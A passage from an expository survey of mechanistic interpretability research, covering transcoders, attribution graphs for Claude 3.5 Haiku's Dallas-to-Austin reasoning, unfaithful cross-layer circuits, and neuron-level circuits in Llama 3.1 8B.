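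Hanna and colleagues then patched each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron could do the comparison, because a neuron's output weights are fixed. Its activation can only scale one pattern of raised and lowered years, whereas the correct pattern depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than.

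Transcoder features also have fixed output patterns, so they too have to work in combination. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the layer 10 features whose activations varied most over 100 prompts, one for each start year from 1700 to 1799. The features received the start year through head 1 in layer 9, which was also in Hanna and colleagues' circuit. Reading the weights alone pointed to the right inputs, because the strongest fixed connections through this head came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

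Each of the three most variable features responds most strongly to a certain range of start years, and raises the scores of years after that range while lowering those of earlier years. As a simplified example, one feature might respond to start years in the 30s and raise the scores of years from 40 up, while another responds to the 60s and raises the scores of years from 70 up. Only the first would be active for 1732, and only the second for 1765. The layer's output therefore changes with the start year, even though the pattern of scores each feature raises and lowers stays the same.

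Dunefsky and colleagues compared these features with neurons by keeping only those whose activations varied most and setting the rest to zero. When fewer than 24 were kept, features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raises all years about equally. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to do as well.

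The features give a simpler account of layer 10, but the comparison overstates their advantage in some ways. The researchers left out feature 5315 only after seeing the harm it did, even though it is part of what the transcoder learned. Zero ablation also puts neurons at a disadvantage, so mean ablation would have been fairer. Most transcoder features are at zero anyway, and the output bias can supply the layer's average output, whereas setting thousands of GELU neurons to zero removes their average contribution.

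The score is also lenient, because a model that always answered 99 would get a nearly perfect score without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year, by subtracting the probability of the year just before it from the probability of the year just after it. GPT-2 Small averaged 6.0% on this measure. Dunefsky and colleagues reported only the first score, so it is unclear whether a few features for broad ranges of years reproduce this sharp rise.

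### How well transcoders reproduce a layer

Later comparisons with SAEs mostly favour transcoders. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that transcoders sometimes reconstruct a layer's output less accurately, but that adding a linear shortcut from input to output fixes this. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoders with this shortcut had more interpretable features than SAEs and raised the loss less in every model tested. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a model whose true features are known, and transcoders came closer to those features on every measure. However, that model's MLP layers have nearly the same form as a transcoder, so a transcoder could in principle copy them perfectly, which may not be true of GPT-2's layers.

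*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's own weights into components. These gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders did, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers. Part of the advantage may come from training the components on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

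A transcoder can also match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training text. If the MLP outputs x₁ and the transcoder outputs x₂, the error is zero on every token. But if an experimenter raises only x₁ by 1, the MLP's output rises by 1 and the transcoder's doesn't change. A circuit traced through this transcoder would lead to the wrong upstream features.

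*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looks for this kind of mismatch by comparing derivatives. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, it calculates how a small change in each input number would change each output number, in the MLP and in its transcoder. In the layer the paper studies most closely, the similarity between the two sets of derivatives is only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity comes from features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match a single neuron's weights. The remaining features alone reach only about 0.05.

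These near-copies of neurons account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. They are also more stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, and in most settings, most of the features that appeared in both were near-copies. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. A fixed connection to a feature that appears in only one transcoder training run is weak evidence about the model itself.

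Transcoder features capture some patterns that single neurons don't. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself. This was almost never true of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents such features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons can replace a layer better than transcoders after a small correction. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and passed the layer's output through a trained linear map. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was less accurate. Without the map, the selected neurons did badly. The greater-than comparison used neurons without this correction, so the published curve might greatly overstate how many are needed. But Shabalin and Piotrowski studied newer models with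 gated neurons, and the result may not carry over to GPT-2 Small.

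## From Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the features behind this answer and finds two routes, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin. The evidence for the route through Texas is strong, because replacing the model's "Texas" features with "California" features changes the answer to "Sacramento". The direct route is less certain, because the kind of transcoder used in the paper can make a chain of steps look like a single step.

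### Features that write to many layers

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer. A full set of them, one for each layer of a deep model, tends to produce long circuits, because successive layers often strengthen the same property and each layer has its own feature for it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed output of layer 7, for example, is

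sum over all features in layers 1 to 7 of (activation × the feature's decoder vector for layer 7)

Training adjusts all layers together, with a penalty that limits how many features are active. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it fails to reproduce a fair amount of the MLPs' output.

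Cross-layer transcoders do make the circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path with seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder's path had "Copenhagen" features only in layer 1.

### A replacement model for one prompt

If the transcoder replaced Haiku's MLPs without correction, its errors would accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run Haiku on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add that difference back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from that run.

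The only nonlinearities left are those of the features, so the input to each feature is a weighted sum. The local replacement model also gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

An attribution graph shows the terms of these sums. Its nodes are the active features on each token, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target feature t is

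edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

On a single token, the weight through the residual stream is the sum of several virtual weights, because s writes to several layers before t reads. If s reads at layer 5 and t at layer 8, s has decoder vectors for layers 5, 6 and 7 that can reach t. If their dot products with t's encoder vector are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is 0.6. Paths through attention heads add terms scaled by the frozen attention weights, so part of the total weight holds only for this prompt.

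Here is how the edges might add up for a feature that promotes "Austin", with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everything else, including error terms | | | −0.7 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The features use JumpReLU, a nonlinearity that outputs zero when the sum is below a learned threshold and leaves the sum unchanged when it is above. This feature's sum is 3.0, which exceeds its threshold of 2.5, so its activation is 3.0. Without the "Texas" edge the sum would be 1.0, and without the "say a capital" edge it would be 1.8, so removing either edge would make the feature inactive.

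### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge into a node and divide by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. In the table, the absolute values add up to 4.4, and the "Texas" feature's share is 2.0 / 4.4, or 0.45. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and a node's influence is the total over all its paths to the output. With the shares in a matrix A, the influences are the entries of

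B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three steps, and so on. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For Qwen-3 models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* saves computation at an earlier stage by tracing inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features, which takes between a few seconds and two minutes per graph.

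Taking absolute values discards the sign, so an inhibiting input counts as much as an exciting one. Two large inputs that cancel each other out would still both survive pruning. The edges keep their signs, so a reader can check for such cancellation.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues group features with similar roles by hand. Their "Texas" group contains features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The grouping is subjective, but they chose the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

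### The routes to Austin

In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, and features for the word "state" contribute to a lesser extent. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of capital names in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating a "say Austin" group.

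There is also an edge straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

### Suppressing and swapping features

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their original activation. The results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* were:

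| Group suppressed | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" (98%) |
| "Dallas" | "Albany" (34%), "Sacramento" (33%) |
| "State" | "Austin" (91%) |
| "Capital" | "Texas" (66%) |
| "Say a capital" | "Texas" (76%) |
| "Texas" | No clear favourite, with "Austin" at 6% |

Most of this fits the graph well. Without "Dallas", Haiku still names a state capital, but no longer the right one. Without "capital" or "say a capital", it names the state instead. From the graph, we would also expect other capitals without "Texas", but much of the probability went to words such as "located" and "not".

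The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features from similar prompts about other places. The "California" features, for example, came from a prompt about the state containing Oakland:

| Features inserted | Strength | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | "Sacramento" (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | "Atlanta" (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | "Victoria" (92%) |
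| China | 8× | "Beijing" (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | "Constantinople" (93%) |

The swaps are better evidence than the suppressions because a swap has to produce one particular new answer, whereas suppressing important features could spoil an answer in many ways. If Haiku had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, swapping in "California" features would not be expected to produce "Sacramento" in a sentence about Dallas. Features for places other than US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that they fit less naturally into this circuit.

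The swaps don't show how much each route normally contributes. Setting a feature to −2 times its activation changes its contribution by three times the normal amount. In the invented example, the "Texas" edge would go from 2.0 to −4.0, a change of 6.0, whereas setting the feature to zero would change it by only 2.0. Such a large change could override a shortcut that matters in normal use.

Ameisen and colleagues needed such large changes because smaller ones often left the output the same, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed cross-layer transcoder features one at a time in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect.

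Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. When researchers change a "Dallas" feature and hold attention fixed, its direct effect on a "Texas" feature follows from the same decoder and encoder vectors that define the edge. The fall in "Texas" activations after suppressing "Dallas" is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Later effects, especially on the final answer, are a stronger test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but the researchers measure the effects in the original model's output.

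### How closely the two models agree

The main measurements come from an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, not from Haiku. When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all of that model's MLPs, without error terms or frozen attention, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

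A second test measured how well influence in the graph predicts the effect of removing a feature. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the measured change in the later feature's activation was 0.72. This makes the graph useful for picking out the connections that matter. But the test compared only sizes, so it doesn't show how often the graph gets the direction right.

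Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine of about 0.8, so roughly two-thirds (0.8² = 0.64) of the squared size of the actual change lay in the predicted direction. The difference grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the change became inaccurate faster than the predicted direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause this, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the replacement model doesn't.

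So the graphs are fairly reliable for identifying which groups of features matter, but much less reliable for predicting how much a given change will affect a feature's activation many layers later. The Dallas claims are about groups of features. The example was also chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

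Several other groups have since built similar graphs for smaller open models. In a joint review of that work, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the contributors call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general.

### What frozen attention hides

For the model to answer the Dallas prompt, attention heads have to carry information from "Dallas" and "capital" to the end of the sentence. As with the GPT-2 Small circuits, the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to those words. The interventions don't show this either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

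Sometimes the graph leaves out the whole explanation for an output. When a passage mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends on a second "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows features on the earlier "Sally" feeding directly into the output "Sally". This is accurate but unhelpful, because it doesn't show why the model attended to that name.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this in July 2025. A head's attention score depends on two tokens, the one that receives information (the query) and the one that supplies it (the key). Apart from terms for biases and errors, the score is

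sum over all pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight for that pair)

The weight for each pair is fixed because it comes from the two features' vectors and the head's matrices. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

In one example, the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, yes or no. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". They expected the model to work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer were broadly similar in both cases, but different heads carried them. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't.

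Suppose a head of the first kind has a weight of 0.5 for the pair "yellow" and "banana", and −0.4 for "red" and "banana". If the colour feature has an activation of 2.0 and the banana feature 3.0, the scores are

yellow: 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.5 = 3.0

red: 2.0 × 3.0 × −0.4 = −2.4

If the only alternative is another token with a score of 0, the head puts 95% of its attention on "banana" in the yellow sentence and 8% in the red one. So the same "banana" activation has a large downstream effect in the yellow sentence and hardly any in the red one. A graph with frozen attention would include both results but not explain why they differ.

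Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing a "yellow" feature and activating a "red" one. They made both changes only where these heads compute their scores for the colour word. Attention shifted from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The method has drawbacks. It uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so connections through the MLPs are no longer linear. It also explains each attention score separately, although attention depends on how a token's score compares with all the others. Finally, many heads may contribute to one edge. Training a model to attend more sparsely would reduce this problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, and 90% of the attribution between features could then be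 explained with 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens.

### When two steps look like one

A feature that writes to every later layer can reproduce the result of a later step without performing that step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a toy model whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand.

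The model has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer detects the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The output i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

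A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer through their decoder vectors for the second layer. The resulting circuit links the inputs to the differences and to the answer, but does not link the differences to the answer. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same model found both steps.

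An intervention would reveal the problem, but no test on the 16 inputs would. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, e, g and i are all 1. Forcing e to 0 then changes the model's answer to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the transcoder's circuit, the answer would stay at 1 because it doesn't depend on e.

The sparsity penalty encourages this outcome. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 2 if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 4 if they belong to separate features. Once an early feature is active, using it in place of later ones therefore adds little to the penalty.

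### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Real models provide similar but less conclusive evidence. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while those in the ordinary transcoder graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers.

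The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation, with links running almost directly from the input words to the answer. The graph from ordinary transcoders also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made Gemma predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

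That experiment shows that the verb features affect the prediction, an effect the cross-layer graph left out. It doesn't show that the ordinary transcoders represent the rest of the circuit correctly. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

Ameisen and colleagues had already raised this risk. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph leaves out this exchange, and if it also happens in the original model, the graph misrepresents the mechanism.

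### A transcoder that memorises

Ordinary transcoders aren't immune either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. The natural solution uses two features per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The transcoder found this solution until Olah repeated one data point, which had the value 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. When this point made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it. Memorising the point reduced the sparsity penalty because one feature was active instead of three, although the original layer processes the point like any other.

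The error shows up when one input changes. Suppose the special feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions. On the repeated point, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original layer gives 1.1, 1, 1, but the special feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. A circuit based on this feature would wrongly include influences from the first input on the second and third outputs.

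This suggests penalising differences in how the two layers respond to small changes in their inputs. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly off. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and cautions that a perfect match may not be desirable in models with superposition, where some of these responses are side effects of overlapping features.

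### What survives for Dallas

As Olah notes, matching the original model at every layer limits how far a transcoder can depart from it, but the Boolean transcoder matched both layers perfectly and still left out a step. Interventions in the original model are a better check, at least on the steps that a graph contains. Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento" when the "California" features replaced the "Texas" ones, and skipped steps cannot explain this change. If the transcoder tends to hide intermediate steps, finding one is more convincing.

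The shortcut, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", may include computation that Haiku does in several steps, because a "Dallas" feature can write to many later layers. Researchers could check this by changing only the MLP output of the layer where the "Dallas" feature reads, while holding all later MLP outputs fixed. If "say Austin" still changes about as much as the edge predicts, the link is direct. If it barely changes, later layers must contribute, either by strengthening the signal or through a step that the graph leaves out.

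Changes to the transcoder might also help. One proposal is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training.

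A more ambitious approach trains transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few upstream features. A learned mask switches each virtual weight on or off for all texts, and a penalty keeps most of them off. This should remove large but useless weights between features that are never active together, while letting useful inhibitory weights stay. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but a large share of the features had stopped activating. The attention patterns also still came from the original model.

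Sparse connections make a circuit easier to read, but they don't necessarily prevent skipped steps. In the Boolean example, the transcoder that skips a step has no connections between features, so a penalty on connections would favour it over the correct one. Researchers have since traced the same task in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. This avoids this particular problem because it doesn't require a trained substitute for the MLPs.

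## Measuring how much one neuron drives another in Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, also answers the Dallas question, and it seems to use much the same steps as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora and colleagues traced these steps through the model's own neurons and scored the connections between them. There is good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but the evidence for individual connections is weaker because the main experiments measured the model's output rather than the activation of the downstream neuron.

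### Before and after the output weights

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and their output weights turn the activations into 4,096 numbers that are added to the residual stream. Some earlier studies counted those output numbers as neurons too. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used "neuron" for any single position in a model's internal vectors. It took about 1,500 such neurons to explain half of the small model Pythia-70M's performance on a grammar task, whereas fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of it. Results like this made neurons look like a poor unit for circuits.

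"Neuron" can mean either an MLP activation, before the output weights are applied, or an MLP output. Arora and colleagues compared the two and found that circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from outputs.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a layer outputs only four numbers, and one neuron has an activation of 2.0 and output weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. The neuron adds 1.0, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.2 to the output. Its whole contribution is a single number before the output weights are applied, but is spread over four afterwards, and in Llama it could be spread over 4,096. Each output number also mixes contributions from every other active neuron, so a circuit that includes one also includes part of what those neurons contribute.

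Arora and colleagues hypothesize that because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, it encourages useful properties to line up with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable singles out one position in the output vector. The scores they measured fit this hypothesis. A few activations had very high scores, so a short list captured much of the total effect. The highest-scoring activations were also spread across the model's depth, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

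### Integrated gradients

To find the neurons that matter, the researchers need a score for each one. The earlier standard, integrated gradients, compares two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and a measure of the model's output, such as its preference for "are" over "is". For one neuron, it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation on both inputs, say 3.0 on "The parents" and 1.0 on "The parent".
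2. Run the model on "The parents" with the neuron set to 1.2, then 1.4, and so on up to 3.0.
3. At each of these ten values, calculate the derivative of the output measure with respect to the activation.
4. Average the ten derivatives and multiply by the difference between the two activations, here 2.0.

With enough steps, the score equals the exact change in the output when that neuron alone moves from 1.0 to 3.0. But each step needs its own backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back through the layers. Ten steps can also be too few in a deep model, where the derivative may change sharply between steps.

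### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks, and Arora and colleagues developed their version at the same time. RelP runs the model normally, then calculates derivatives as if most of its nonlinear parts were fixed multipliers:

| Part of Llama | What RelP does in the backward pass |
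|---|---|
| RMSNorm, a form of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean | Freezes the divisor |
| SiLU, which multiplies a sum by a number between 0 and 1 | Freezes that number |
| Attention | Freezes the attention weights |
| The product of a gated neuron's two sums | Halves the derivative |

The last rule prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's two sums are 2 and 3, and SiLU's frozen multiplier for the first is 0.88. The activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its derivative and adding the results gives 10.6, because each input counts once through each sum. Halving each derivative reduces the total to 5.3.

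RelP's scores therefore divide up a neuron's activation instead of measuring what would happen without each input. In the first worked example, GELU multiplied a sum of 0.6 by about 0.73, and RelP freezes that number:

| Part of the sum | Value | Share of the activation under RelP |
|---|---|---|
| First upstream neuron | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Second upstream neuron | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Third upstream neuron | −0.4 | −0.29 |
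| Bias | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.44 |

Zero ablation of the first neuron removes 0.60. RelP's estimate of 0.87 is too high, but it is closer than the ordinary derivative's 1.1.

In deep models, the ordinary derivative can be far worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of prompts and compared the measured effects with quick estimates. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.006 with estimates from ordinary derivatives and 0.956 with estimates from RelP. They summed the scores within each layer's output, so the test doesn't show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron.

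RelP can do better than integrated gradients, even though integrated gradients is exact in principle. One possible reason is that circuit tests replace almost every neuron in the model at once, and the effects of changing neurons one at a time don't add up to the effect of changing them together. RelP may suit these tests better because its shares do add up.

### Scoring a connection

The score for a connection, or edge, uses the same calculation with a downstream neuron in place of the output:

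edge = upstream activation × derivative of the downstream activation with respect to the upstream one, in the linearised model

If the upstream activation is 2.0 and the derivative is 0.3, the edge is 2.0 × 0.3, or 0.6. Arora and colleagues convert the edge into its share of the final output. If the downstream activation is 1.5, the upstream neuron accounts for 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, of it. If the downstream neuron contributes 4.0 to the output score, 1.6 of that flows through this edge. Dividing by the downstream activation also handles signs, which matters because gated neurons can have strongly negative activations.

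A derivative adds up the influence along every path between two neurons. In the earlier example, where neuron A raised C by 0.6 directly but lowered it by 0.8 through B, the full derivative is the total effect, −0.2. To get the direct effect, the researchers block the backward pass at every MLP between the two neurons, which treats the activations there as constants. This removes the path through B, so the derivative is 0.6.

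"Direct" here means only that no MLP neuron lies between the two neurons. The influence can still pass through attention heads, so a neuron on "Dallas" can have an edge to a neuron several tokens later.

Direct effects suit a circuit diagram better. If the edge from A to C included the route through B, the diagram would count that route twice, since it also has edges from A to B and from B to C. In the tests that follow, blocking the intermediate MLPs improved the results.

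### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on the agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. The model has to choose a verb that matches its subject in four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Beginning | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
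| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each type, they averaged the scores over 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested those neurons on 40 held-out pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. The output measure, m, is the correct verb's logit minus the other verb's.

The benchmark has two scores. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation:

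faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means every neuron is at its average. Completeness uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, confusingly, completeness 0. If m is 5.0 for the full model, 1.0 with nothing, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without it, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

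With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. This is a tiny fraction of the candidates, since the model has 458,752 neurons and the method counts each one separately on every token. Neurons also did as well as sparse autoencoder features with RelP, whereas the features did somewhat better with integrated gradients. In comparisons on Gemma 2 models using integrated gradients, activations also did better than MLP outputs.

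Many of the neurons respond to features relevant to the task. In a larger circuit for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons on "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers, and one of them, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. On "cars", the last word before the verb, the top neurons are in very late layers and respond to verb forms or the words around them.

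RelP seems to matter most for comparing neurons, and its advantage is smaller for larger units. On a benchmark where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average error in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for a method based on ordinary derivatives.

### The test of the edges

To test the connections, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the edges between them, and removed the weakest edges. They also removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. RelP with intermediate MLPs blocked did best, with over 80% faithfulness when about 100,000 edges remained. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also report at most 500,000 candidates per example, which would make it at least 20%. Among 1,000 neurons, 100,000 edges is still an average of about 100 incoming edges per neuron.

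The paper's formula for this evaluation sets whole neurons to their averages. If the researchers applied it as written, a neuron that stayed in the circuit kept all its connections, including the ones they had removed from the diagram. The result would then show that the edge scores identify a good set of neurons, but not that these neurons influence each other through the remaining edges rather than the removed ones.

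*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in five Pythia models. One evaluation kept only the edges in the circuit, and the other kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Dallas in Llama's neurons

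Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of it. For Dallas, that left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful, using descriptions that a language model had written in an earlier project. The 23 fall into the same six groups as the features in Haiku:

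| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" (one neuron) |

Some of these labels are imprecise. The "Dallas" group has no neuron specific to Dallas, and its two neurons would fit almost as well in the "Texas" group.

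The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in a way that matched the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Suppressing the "state" features hardly changed Haiku's answer either.

The researchers varied the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23), from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital. The finding is also more general than a circuit for one prompt, because the neuron had the same effect for many states.

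A follow-up removes the hand-picking. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sorted the neurons into 64 groups automatically, according to which input tokens their activations depend on and which answers they promote. A language model then labelled the groups. The normal probability of "Austin" was 96.5%, and the researchers set one group at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
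| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer (93.4%) |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |
| Most other groups | Little change |

The last row serves as a control. If disturbing any group of neurons could change the answer, the effects of the "capital" and "Texas" groups would be weak evidence of their roles.

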